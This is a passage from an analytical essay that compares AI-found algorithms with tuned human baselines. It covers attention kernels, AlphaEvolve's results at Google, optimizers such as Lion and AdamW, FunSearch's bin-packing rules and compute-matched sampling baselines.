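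The corrected figure of 1.49 is still relative to default PyTorch. It is evidence that the system can write correct and useful kernels, but not that they would beat a specialist's.

### Attention kernels

Attention is the operation that lets a language model combine information from different positions in a text. It takes up so much computing time that specialists have spent years optimizing it, so beating their kernels is a stronger result than beating PyTorch. NVIDIA has a closed-source attention kernel in cuDNN, and the open-source FlashAttention series has had a new version for each recent generation of NVIDIA chips, most recently FlashAttention-4 for Blackwell.

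*AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA project in which a coding agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a Blackwell attention kernel for seven days without human help. The agent read documentation, edited the code, ran it and looked at where the time went. It kept a new version only if the output was correct and the kernel ran at least as fast as before. It tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions. Its reference material included the source code of FlashAttention-4, so it could build on the best open human work.

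NVIDIA's headline gains of up to 3.5% over cuDNN and up to 10.5% over FlashAttention-4 are both for causal attention, in which a position cannot use later ones. The smallest gain over cuDNN there was 0.4%. Without this restriction, the new kernel was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long sequences and indistinguishable in speed from both cuDNN and FlashAttention-4 on short ones.

The comparison meets most of the conditions for tuning parity. All three kernels ran at the same 16-bit precision on the same type of GPU. Chen and colleagues used the timing script from the FlashAttention-4 project and averaged ten runs. NVIDIA also develops cuDNN, so they are unlikely to have configured it badly. But the agent had spent the week optimising for the same eight configurations used in the test, while cuDNN and FlashAttention-4 have to work well on many others.

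Chen and colleagues dealt with this by testing a wider grid of 80 combinations of batch size, sequence length and masking.

| Test | Average or range of gains over cuDNN | Average or range of gains over FlashAttention-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four causal configurations used in the search | 0.4% to 3.5% | 5.0% to 10.5% |
| Grid of 80 configurations | 10.0% on average | 3.0% on average |

The AI-written kernel was still faster overall, but the stronger human baseline was cuDNN on the causal configurations from the search and FlashAttention-4 on the wider grid. A user who wants speed would choose the faster of the two for each configuration. The kernel's average gain over that choice on the grid is at most 3%, because the faster baseline is never slower than FlashAttention-4. The kernel beat cuDNN in 68 of the 80 configurations and FlashAttention-4 in 74, so it beat both in at least 62.

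The ranking of the human kernels changes again in *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which covers models for data in tables. It finds that FlashAttention-4 is generally slower than cuDNN on longer sequences and on attention along columns. A fair test therefore uses the best human attention program in each case. *CuBridge* (2026) does this with FlashInfer, a hand-tuned attention library with several interfaces, by reporting results for whichever interface was fastest.

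One of the agent's improvements was a change of settings. Groups of threads on the GPU share a fixed number of registers, and FlashAttention-4 gives 192 to each unit in the first group, 80 in the second and 48 in the third. The agent found that the second group was running out and changed the split to 184, 88 and 56. This made attention without causal masking 2.1% faster and had no measurable effect on causal attention. A human engineer with enough patience could have made the same change. The same change would not necessarily help FlashAttention-4, though, because the agent's kernel by then needed fewer registers in the first group.

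On other kernels, the speed-up also depended heavily on the competing code. With the same seven-day budget, the agent produced code that ran up to 4.1 times as fast as an open-source library for a newer type of attention, but took only about 5% less time than NVIDIA's library on an operation from the protein-folding program AlphaFold. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the most likely explanation is that the open-source code had far more room for improvement.

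All of these measurements come from NVIDIA, and nobody appears to have published an independent rerun. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues at Snowflake and Carnegie Mellon University have tried something similar with their own system. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), they had a coding agent write attention kernels for Blackwell and for the previous generation, Hopper. A human expert guided the agent with questions and instructions but wrote none of the kernel code. The team compared the kernels with progressively stronger baselines.

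| Test | Speed relative to FlashAttention | Relative to the fastest open-source kernel | Relative to the fastest kernel available, including cuDNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, 182 cases | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| Blackwell, 124 cases | 1.46 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Of these, 55 cases like those in the FlashAttention papers | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| Of these, 8 cases from production use | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.02 |

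On Blackwell, the agent's kernel was on average 46% faster than FlashAttention-4, but only 7% faster than the best existing kernel for each case when cuDNN was included. The best existing kernels were therefore already about 36% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average (1.46/1.07), so most of the 46% gain was a difference between existing expert-written kernels. On the cases that resemble those in the FlashAttention papers, the agent's kernel was 8% slower than the best alternative.

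Even the remaining 7% comes partly from outside the kernel. Oliaro and colleagues timed the whole call, including the work that the main processor does before the GPU starts, and they acknowledge that this overhead inflates the results for very short computations. Anyone who makes many short calls does save time, but the saving is weak evidence of how well the agent writes GPU code.

Oliaro and colleagues have released their kernels, their test program and the full record of the agent's work, so anyone with the right GPU can repeat the measurements or compare the kernels with a stronger competitor.

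### AlphaEvolve's gains inside Google

The AlphaEvolve team compared its results with code Google was using at the time. This baseline is demanding in one respect, since Google has good reason to keep such code efficient. But outsiders cannot see most of that code, so they cannot check how good it was.

| Reported gain | What the team compared it with | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
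| 23% on a matrix-multiplication kernel | A rule written by Google's engineers | Whether the figure fits the next one |
| 1% of Gemini's training time | Training with the old rule | Whether the figure fits the previous one |
| 0.7% of data-centre computing resources | The scheduling rule then in use | The new rule, on their own workloads |
| 32% on an attention kernel | Code generated by a compiler | Very little |

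**The matrix kernel.** A chip multiplies large matrices in tiles, small blocks that fit into its fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. Engineers can write a rule that picks a tile size for any shape, or use an autotuner, a program that times many tile sizes for one shape and keeps the fastest. The 23% is the gain Novikov and colleagues measured when they replaced the rule written by Google's engineers with AlphaEvolve's. They collected matrix shapes from real use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the other half to test whether the rule worked on new shapes.

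The AlphaEvolve team doesn't report how the new rule compares with an autotuner. For any one shape, an autotuner that tries every tile size will do at least as well as any rule, but researchers have to wait while it runs and rerun it whenever a shape changes. The new rule may have given Google's researchers the speed of a well-tuned kernel without the wait, which would be valuable, but without that comparison we can't tell how close it came. The team also claims that AlphaEvolve took days where engineers would have needed months, which suggests the main saving was in skilled labour.

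Amdahl's law gives a way to check the 23% against the 1%. If p is the kernel's original share of the training time, the total falls by

p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.187p.

Setting this equal to 0.01 gives p ≈ 0.053, so the kernel must have taken about 5% of Gemini's training time. The "1%" could be rounded from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, which would put p between about 3% and 8%. That is a plausible share for one important kernel, so the two figures are consistent.

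**The data-centre rule.** Novikov and colleagues print the new scheduling rule in full. For each machine that could run a job, let c be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Google's scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score. If a job would use half of the free capacity of both kinds, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would use 20% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory, the score is −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. The rule prefers the first machine, because the second would be left with plenty of idle processors and hardly any memory to go with them.

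A company with its own job records could test this rule in an afternoon, but to reproduce the 0.7% it would need Google's job records and the old rule, which the team did not publish. AlphaEvolve started from that old rule, so the 0.7% measures an improvement on one particular piece of code. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's rule performed better than a deep reinforcement learning approach, but they give no figures. They report no comparison with other simple rules that balance processors and memory. A scheduling specialist might well have written a rule this short, and it would be useful to know how much of the 0.7% a few days of human work would have recovered.

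**The attention code.** AlphaEvolve's 32% speed-up can't be compared directly with the 3.5% that NVIDIA's agent gained over cuDNN, because the baselines were very different. Google's engineers had written FlashAttention in a high-level language, and a compiler had turned it into low-level GPU code. AlphaEvolve edited the compiled code for a single configuration of one unnamed model, making the attention kernel 32% faster and the preparation and clean-up code around it 15% faster. Novikov and colleagues call the compiled code highly optimised already, but they don't say how fast cuDNN or a hand-written kernel would have been on the same task. The result is therefore good evidence that the compiler left room for improvement, but not evidence about whether AlphaEvolve can beat expert GPU programmers.

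### Lion and the under-tuned AdamW

Equal tuning is hardest to achieve for optimizers, the algorithms that train neural networks, because testing each setting means training a whole model. An optimizer adjusts the network's parameters after each batch of training data, using the gradient g, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error.

AdamW has been the standard choice for language models for years. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Apart from a term that gradually shrinks the parameters, called weight decay, it changes each parameter by

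−η × m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In 2023 a search over short programs found a simpler optimizer, Lion. It changes each parameter by

−η × sign(βm + (1 − β)g),

where β is a number between 0 and 1. Only the sign of the combined gradient matters, so every parameter moves by the same amount in one direction or the other. Lion doesn't need v, which means it stores one running average per parameter where AdamW stores two. Its discoverers claimed that it outperformed Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, on a wide range of tasks.

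Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested Lion, AdamW and nine other optimizers on language models under equal tuning. They had noticed that many papers on new optimizers took AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006, which is far too low for a model with about 100 million parameters. In one of their tuning runs for a model of similar size, the best value was 0.008, about 13 times as high. Retuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. Most of the new optimizers were claimed to be twice as fast as AdamW, so this change alone could account for the entire claimed speed-up.

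Copying AdamW's settings can also put a new optimizer at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues found that Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. A tester who gave both the same value for fairness would handicap one of them, as with the shared block size in the invented example.

The researchers tuned all the optimizers equally. For each one, they tried a range of values for one setting at a time, kept the best value, and went through all the settings again until nothing improved noticeably. They did this at several model sizes and amounts of training data. To measure speed, they took the error a new optimizer reached by the end of training and calculated how much data AdamW would have needed to match it. A speed-up of 1.4 means that AdamW would have needed 1.4 times as much data.

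| Optimizer | Earlier claim against Adam or AdamW | Result with 0.13 to 0.52 billion parameters | Result with 1.2 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lion | Better on many tasks | Between slightly faster and 5% slower | Not tested |
| Sophia | 2× | No significant speed-up | Not tested |
| Soap | 1.4× | About 1.3× to 1.4× | About 1.1× |
| Muon | 2× | About 1.3× to 1.4× | About 1.1× |

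Soap's inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately, and their original claim was the closest to the new measurements. Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate but still ended up with a weak baseline, because their software did not shuffle the training data completely. This made a low learning rate look best for AdamW, and with properly shuffled data Sophia's advantage disappeared.

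Other evidence also suggests that the remaining gains are modest. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10% to 15% less data than AdamW to reach the same error, which corresponds to a speed-up of 1.11 to 1.18. The ranking of the newer optimizers is less settled. In a study from about the same time as Wen and colleagues' work, Semenov and colleagues found that Muon did worse than some refined versions of AdamW. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to batch size, because Semenov's group used much smaller batches for its smaller models. If that is right, both rankings may be correct for the hardware each group used.

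Lion does not reliably train language models faster than a well-tuned AdamW, and it did worse relative to AdamW as the models grew. Wen and colleagues did not test images or other kinds of data, so they have not refuted the original claim there. Lion also uses less memory than AdamW, however AdamW is tuned. If a model barely fits on the available chips, halving the optimizer's storage could easily be worth a 5% slowdown.

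## Did FunSearch's bin-packing rules beat good human rules?

Each of FunSearch's bin-packing rules came from a search on one particular kind of data. On that kind of data, the rules clearly beat BestFit, the main rule FunSearch's developers compared them with, but on other data they often do worse. BestFit is a general-purpose rule with no settings to retune, unlike AdamW, which a careful tester can retune before comparing it with a newer optimizer. In 2025, two researchers published a simpler specialised rule that does slightly better than FunSearch's rules on FunSearch's own test cases.

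### Packing items as they arrive

Bin packing means fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. Companies face versions of it when they cut pieces from standard lengths of material or assign jobs to computers. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next one appears.

Three simple rules are standard:

- FirstFit puts the item in the earliest-opened bin that has room for it.
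- BestFit puts it in the fullest bin that has room, which leaves the smallest gap.
- WorstFit puts it in the emptiest open bin that has room.

All three open a new bin only when the item fits in none of the open ones.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues treated bin-packing rules as functions that take an item's size and the free space in each bin, and return a score for each bin. A fixed program then puts the item in the bin with the highest score. FunSearch started from BestFit's function and rewrote it separately for two kinds of random data.

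In the first kind, bins hold 150 units and item sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. Four test sets in the OR-Library, a public collection of optimisation problems, use this distribution, Uniform(20,100). FunSearch evolved its rule for this kind on 20 random lists of 120 items. In the second kind, bins hold 100 units and sizes follow a Weibull distribution with shape 3 and scale 45. This is a slightly lopsided bell curve with an average of about 40, and nearly nine in ten sizes lie between 20 and 65. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose it because Weibull distributions resemble many real scheduling problems. FunSearch evolved its rule for this kind on five lists of 5,000 items.

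They measured how many more bins each rule used than a lower bound, a number that no packing can go below even if the packer sees the whole list in advance. The last column below converts their figures into the share of BestFit's bins that a user would save.

| Test lists | FirstFit | BestFit | FunSearch's rule | Bins saved relative to BestFit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR1 (shortest) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% | 0.5% |
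| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% | 1.8% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% | 2.1% |
| OR4 (longest) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% | 2.4% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% | 3.2% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% | 3.4% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% | 3.6% |

On long lists, the Weibull rule in the last row used only 0.03% more bins than the lower bound, so no other rule, human or evolved, could save more than another 0.03%.

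### How the evolved rules work

FunSearch's rule for the uniform case scores a bin by the gap that the item would leave in it.

| Gap left | 0–2 | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–9 | 10–12 | 13–15 | 16–21 | 22 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Suppose two bins are open, with 55 and 70 units left, and an item of 40 arrives. BestFit puts it in the bin with 55 left, which leaves a gap of 15. No item is smaller than 20, so those 15 units stay empty for good. Under FunSearch's rule, a gap of 15 scores 0.97 and a gap of 30 scores 0.99. The item therefore goes into the bin with 70 left, where an item of 20 to 30 can still use the remaining space. (A new bin would also score 0.99, but the program settles ties in favour of the earlier bin.)

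FunSearch's move makes the next item more likely to need a new bin. After BestFit's move, the open bins have 15 and 70 units left, and 51 of the 81 possible sizes fit without a new bin. After FunSearch's move, they have 55 and 30 left, and only 36 sizes fit. The evolved rule does better only if enough items follow to fill the gaps it has kept usable, which is probably why Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, found that BestFit did better on average for lists of fewer than 90 items.

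Herrmann and Pallez also found that FunSearch's rule is simpler than it looks. An empty bin is always available and scores 0.99, so the program never chooses a bin in which the item would leave a gap of 8 to 21. Removing five of the rule's ten conditions would not change any decision. The remaining conditions nearly amount to a combination of two old rules. The combined rule uses BestFit among the bins where the item would leave a gap of 7 or less. If there are none, it uses FirstFit among the bins where the item would leave a gap of more than 21. When they ran this simplified version on 1,000 random lists of 500 items, it used the same number of bins as FunSearch's rule on 69% of the lists and differed by one bin on the rest.

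The Weibull rule is much harder to understand. Let s be the size of the item, r the free space in a bin, and R the largest free space in any bin. The function first computes

(r − R)²/s + r²/s² + r²/s³

for each bin. It then reverses the sign for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. Finally, it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list, so whether an item goes into a bin depends partly on how full the neighbouring bin is. There is no obvious reason why that should help.

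Herrmann and Pallez worked out what the Weibull rule does by comparing its decisions with WorstFit's, item by item. Roughly, it fills a bin exactly if it can. Otherwise it uses the emptiest open bin if that would leave more than about 20 units free, and opens a new bin if not. This description does not match every decision, and the number 20 appears nowhere in the code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had said that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", and their summary of the bin-packing strategy, that it accepts a small gap only if the gap is very small, is accurate. But to understand the Weibull rule, Herrmann and Pallez needed the kind of experiments they would have run on a program whose code they could not see.

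### Data unlike the training data

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested ten rules on 6,064 lists from 12 datasets. Five were human rules: the three above and two closely related ones. The others were two of FunSearch's rules for the uniform case, its Weibull rule, and two Weibull rules from EoH, a later system that also evolves code with a language model. They mainly measured the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeded the total item size divided by bin capacity.

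BestFit came first overall, with an average excess of 5.85%. FunSearch's main uniform rule, the one in the table of gaps, came second. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last on all 12 datasets, with an average excess of 113.21%, so it used more than twice as many bins as the items would have filled.

Part of this collapse comes from the rules' dependence on units. Doubling every size and capacity leaves the packing problem and BestFit's choices unchanged, but it changes the choices FunSearch's rules make. In the doubled version of the example above, the item has size 80 and the bins have 110 and 140 units left, so the possible gaps are 30 and 60. Both now score 0.99, and the item goes into whichever bin came first.

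The bins in Sim and colleagues' datasets hold up to 1.5 million units, and the paper does not mention rescaling the rules' constants. With bins that large, nearly every placement leaves a gap of more than 21, so the uniform rule effectively becomes FirstFit. This could explain its second place without any ability to generalize to unfamiliar data. The Weibull rule depends on filling bins exactly, which happens often when item sizes are whole numbers up to 100 but almost never when they run to hundreds of thousands.

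BestFit was first or joint first on ten of the 12 datasets. The two exceptions are the only datasets in which every bin holds between 100 and 150 units, as in FunSearch's training data. The second of FunSearch's uniform rules won on one of them, and one of the EoH rules won on the other, a set of Weibull lists with different parameters. Many of the other datasets also consist of lists with only 100 or 200 items, which gives the evolved rules little chance to recover their early losses. So the ranking is weak evidence of how the rules would do on similar data in properly scaled bins.

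This doesn't help the case for FunSearch's Weibull rule, which also came last on those two datasets. The Weibull lists used the same 100-unit bins as the rule's training data and had a million items each. A change in the shape of the distribution was enough to make the rule perform worse than even WorstFit.

Sim and colleagues also confirmed FunSearch's original gains. On new lists of 5,000 items from the training distribution, the Weibull rule had an excess of 0.69%, compared with 4.14% for BestFit. They then built lists meant to be difficult by searching for orders of items, with sizes from 20 to 100, in which one chosen rule beat all the others. FunSearch's two uniform rules came within 1% of the winner on 20% and 28% of the lists they had not won, compared with 12% for BestFit. The uniform rules therefore seem to cope better with unusual orders of items than with unusual sizes.

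### The two-threshold rule

Herrmann and Pallez turned their simplified version of FunSearch's uniform rule into a general recipe with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

1. If the item would leave a gap of at most a in some open bin, put it in the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, consider only the open bins where it would leave a gap of about b or more, and choose among them by FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit.
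3. If there are none, open a new bin.

They tried many pairs of thresholds for each distribution and kept the best.

| Distribution | Best version | Bins saved relative to BestFit | Bins saved relative to FunSearch's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform(20,100) | a = 5, b = 24, with FirstFit | 2.71% | 0.71% |
| Weibull(3,45) | a = 1, b = 21, with WorstFit | 3.39% | 0.12% |

All their runs, including the search for thresholds, took a few minutes on a laptop. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment on Google's cloud service.

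The margin in the uniform case is about a bin and a half on a list of 500 items. Some of it may come from the length of the lists. FunSearch evolved its rule on lists of 120 items, while Herrmann and Pallez seem to have made this comparison on lists of 500. If they also chose their thresholds on the longer lists, their rule had the advantage of being tuned on lists of the same length as the test. They don't say whether they chose the thresholds on the same random lists that they used for the comparison. If they did, any bias should be small, because they had only two numbers to choose and 1,000 lists, and several neighbouring pairs of thresholds did about equally well. Such a bias would matter more for the 0.12% margin in the Weibull case, which is best treated as a tie. That margin also has to come from shorter lists, because at 100,000 items FunSearch's rule was already within 0.03% of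 the lower bound. Herrmann and Pallez found that their rule reaches its long-run performance on much shorter lists than FunSearch's does.

The small number of settings seems to be an advantage. Sim and colleagues tried to improve FunSearch's uniform rule by using a standard tuning program to adjust its ten thresholds on five new lists from the same distribution. The retuned rule was worse, with an excess of 5.16% on OR4, compared with 2.47% for the original. This may be because five lists are too few to tune ten thresholds.

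Herrmann and Pallez say that their rule also generalises better than FunSearch's. They tested both on several other uniform and Weibull distributions, and theirs did better on every one. But they chose new thresholds for each distribution and left the evolved rules unchanged. They acknowledge that with fixed thresholds their rule is just as specialised. It can also do badly if every item is smaller than b, because it then stops filling a bin while about b units are still free. In bins of capacity c, it can need c/(c − b) times as many bins as the best packing. For the uniform thresholds that is 150/126, or 19% more. Their method of choosing thresholds does carry over to new data, because refitting takes minutes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues could also have run FunSearch again for each distribution, but that would have taken much more computation.

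Herrmann and Pallez derived the two-threshold rule from FunSearch's rules by studying them and removing what was unnecessary, much as FunSearch had started from BestFit. They accept that this resembles the process Romera-Paredes and colleagues had proposed, in which a system suggests a solution and researchers find the useful idea in it. They also concede that knowing a better rule than BestFit existed may have helped them find one. Their result shows that two numbers are enough to match FunSearch's rules, but not that anyone would have chosen those numbers in 2023.

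### Was BestFit a fair baseline?

BestFit uses no information about future items. FunSearch generated on the order of a million candidate programs and scored them on data from the same distribution that the chosen rule would be tested on. The performance gap between the two rules therefore reflects both knowledge of the distribution and FunSearch's method.

In the uniform case, FunSearch's rule uses 2.0% fewer bins than BestFit on lists of 500 items, and a two-threshold rule fitted to the same distribution uses 2.71% fewer. A specialist who knew the distribution and asked which gaps were worth leaving could therefore have achieved all of FunSearch's gain over BestFit. FunSearch's uniform rule does slightly worse than a tuned human baseline of this kind, and its Weibull rule does about as well.

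In December 2023 nobody had published that baseline. Romera-Paredes and colleagues improved on "widely used baselines", as they claimed, but they could have chosen stronger ones. Their review of earlier work mentions rules for online bin packing that researchers had evolved by genetic programming, without a language model. Some of those rules matched BestFit, and at least one, which kept a record of earlier items, beat it. The *Nature* paper's main results include no comparison with these rules.

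The opposite comparison can be just as unfair. Sim and colleagues judged specialised rules by their average performance on data they weren't designed for, where BestFit was bound to look good. They acknowledge that there will always be a trade-off between specialists and generalists. Which test matters depends on the user. A company whose jobs change little from month to month can use a specialised rule, and should compare it with the best specialised rule its own engineers could write. Someone writing a library for unknown users should probably stay with BestFit.

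Herrmann and Pallez object more strongly to the phrase "mathematical discoveries" in the title of the *Nature* paper. Their argument concerns only the bin-packing result, since the cap sets in the same paper answered a question that mathematicians had already asked. They argue that FunSearch had no earlier bin-packing record to beat because, to their knowledge, nobody had studied online packing of random items whose sizes follow a non-uniform distribution, or a uniform one with a lower limit above zero. They suggest this is most likely because nobody thought such cases important.

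### An algorithm from 1999

*A self-organizing bin packing heuristic* (Csirik, Johnson and colleagues, 1999) introduced Sum-of-Squares, an online algorithm for items with whole-number sizes that doesn't need to know the distribution of those sizes. It counts how many partly filled bins have each amount of space left, squares these counts and adds them up. It puts each new item wherever that makes the total smallest.

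In the earlier example, the item has size 40, one bin has 55 units left and another has 70. Suppose there are already nine other bins with 15 units left, two with 30 and three with 110.

| Where the item of 40 goes | Effect on the counts | Change in the sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bin with 55 left | Bins with 15 left rise from 9 to 10; bins with 55 left fall from 1 to 0 | 82 to 100, or +18 |
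| Bin with 70 left | Bins with 30 left rise from 2 to 3; bins with 70 left fall from 1 to 0 | 5 to 9, or +4 |
| New bin | Bins with 110 left rise from 3 to 4 | 9 to 16, or +7 |

Sum-of-Squares chooses the bin with 70 left, as FunSearch's rule does. Gaps of 15 accumulate because no item can fill them, and the penalty for creating another grows with their number. The algorithm therefore doesn't need the smallest item size, 20, as an input.

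In a longer theoretical paper, *On the Sum-of-Squares Algorithm for Bin Packing*, the same group proved results for any fixed distribution of whole-number sizes, including both of the distributions used for FunSearch. They also ran experiments with bins of 100 units and sizes spread evenly from 18 up to various maximums. These uniform distributions have a lower limit above zero, so Herrmann and Pallez's statement that there was no earlier research is too strong. Coffman, Courcoubetis and colleagues had already studied evenly spread sizes starting at 1 in *Perfect Packing Theorems and the Average-Case Behavior*. They showed that for nearly all of these cases, some online algorithm wastes only a constant amount of space on average, however long the list.

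The main theorem about Sum-of-Squares covers distributions that are "perfectly packable", which means that an ideal packer who knew the whole list could make the wasted share of space shrink to zero as the list grew. For these, the expected waste of Sum-of-Squares grows no faster than the square root of the number of items, so its wasted share shrinks to zero as well. Uniform(20,100) with bins of 150 meets the condition. All sizes are equally common, so an ideal packer can fill almost every bin exactly:

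- Sizes from 50 to 100 go in pairs, such as 62 + 88.
- Sizes from 41 to 49 go in pairs that add up to 90, together with two items from 20 to 40 that add up to 60, such as 43 + 47 + 25 + 35.
- The remaining items from 20 to 40 go in fives, such as 20 + 30 + 40 + 25 + 35.

The Weibull case probably qualifies too, because FunSearch's rule came so close to the lower bound on long lists. On a long enough uniform list, Sum-of-Squares should overtake FunSearch's rule, which scores gaps of 0, 1 and 2 the same and so presumably keeps wasting a little space however long the list gets.

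However, "long enough" may mean very long. The proof implies an expected waste of at most √(2Bn) bins, for n items and bins of capacity B. For 500 items from the uniform distribution, that bound is 387 bins, but the items would fill only 200, so the guarantee is useless at that size. For a million items, it is about 17,300 bins out of 400,000, or 4.3%, which is only slightly better than BestFit's excess on OR4. The algorithm probably does much better than this bound, since Csirik and colleagues described its results in 1999 as essentially optimal for distributions of this type. But the experiments in the theoretical paper typically used between 100,000 and 100 million items.

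For distributions that are not perfectly packable, plain Sum-of-Squares can use up to 1.5 times as many bins as the best packing, even on very long lists. Csirik and colleagues fixed this with a version that is given the distribution and mixes in imaginary items of size 1, at a rate calculated from the distribution, to take up the space that even an ideal packer must waste. On long lists, its performance approaches the best possible for any fixed distribution of whole-number sizes. Another version estimates the distribution from the items it has already packed. Researchers therefore knew how to use the distribution in online packing long before FunSearch, at least for very long lists.

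None of the comparisons by Romera-Paredes, Sim, or Herrmann and their colleagues includes Sum-of-Squares, so its performance on lists of a few hundred or a few thousand items from FunSearch's distributions is unknown. Testing it would take little compute, because the algorithm needs at most about 150 comparisons per item in bins of 150 units. If it did as well as FunSearch's rules at those lengths, Sum-of-Squares, then 24 years old, would have been the right baseline in 2023.

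## How much of the gain comes from the AI method rather than from budget and set-up?

FunSearch generated about a million programs, and with that many attempts even a crude method might have found something good. Comparing it with a crude search that uses the same compute is therefore a useful test. People also help these systems by writing the prompt and the starting program and by choosing how to pose the problem.

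### What "the same budget" means

Suppose a language model writes a record-breaking program once in every thousand attempts, so that p = 0.001. All of n independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n. That is 9.5% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. If two teams use the same method, one that makes 100 attempts will most likely report a failure and one that makes 3,000 will most likely report a success. The same formula applies to whole runs. FunSearch's cap-set search succeeded in 4 of 140 runs, and at that rate a team needs 24 runs for an even chance of at least one success.

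Code evolution is supposed to raise p during the search by putting better programs into later prompts. The attempts are then no longer independent. Later programs can get a head start by building on a good idea, but if that idea is mediocre, they may all share its limitations.

Methods given equal money, model calls, evaluations or time usually still differ in at least one of the others. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 per problem for language model use. Their simple methods finished in one to three hours because independent requests can run in parallel, while the elaborate evolutionary method took about ten because it had to wait for earlier scores. The $20 did not cover the processor time for running the programs. Each program could run for up to five minutes, and one that runs its own numerical search for that long does far more computation than one that prints a finished answer,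 though each counts as one evaluation. Two methods that make the same number of model calls may still differ in prompt length or model strength, and two that get the same number of hours may use different numbers of machines.

The choice of language model affects results a good deal. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) compares several models in the same search, on the problem of placing 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. More advanced models consistently did better, averaged over 60 runs. A new search system may therefore beat an older one only because it uses a newer model.

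Human effort is the hardest input to equalise, because developers seldom record it. They may have run a system many times, noticed its typical mistakes and added advice to the prompt before the published run.

### Two simple baselines at $20 a problem

Gideoni, Risi and Gal tested two simple methods. In the first, random sampling, they sent a language model the same request many times, ran every program that came back and kept the best. In the second, sequential sampling, they asked for 20 programs, then added three of those that had run successfully, with their scores, to the prompt for the next 20. They picked the three at random, regardless of score. After ten rounds they started again from nothing.

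AlphaEvolve is not public, so Gideoni and colleagues compared these baselines with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system from Sakana AI. ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings, while sequential sampling has three and random sampling has none. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana, Risi works there, and ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with the runs, so carelessness is unlikely to have put the system at a disadvantage. The team also adjusted some of its settings because it was not competitive at its defaults. All methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended months before AlphaEvolve's results came out. The baselines used only the strongest of these models, while ShinkaEvolve also used cheaper ones.

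The nine problems come from the AlphaEvolve paper. The arrows show whether a higher or a lower value is better.

| Problem | Best before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
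| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap ↓ | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio, 16 points ↓ | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Smallest triangle, 11 points ↑ | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions ↑ | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
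| Circle packing, 26 circles ↑ | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on two. Sequential sampling did so on six and four.

On two of the nine problems, ShinkaEvolve, random sampling and sequential sampling all found the same value, so those problems don't help rank the methods. On the other seven, random sampling beat ShinkaEvolve twice and lost five times, while sequential sampling won four times and lost three. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a second run might have changed some of these results. The title of their paper calls simple baselines "competitive", which fits sequential sampling well and random sampling less well.

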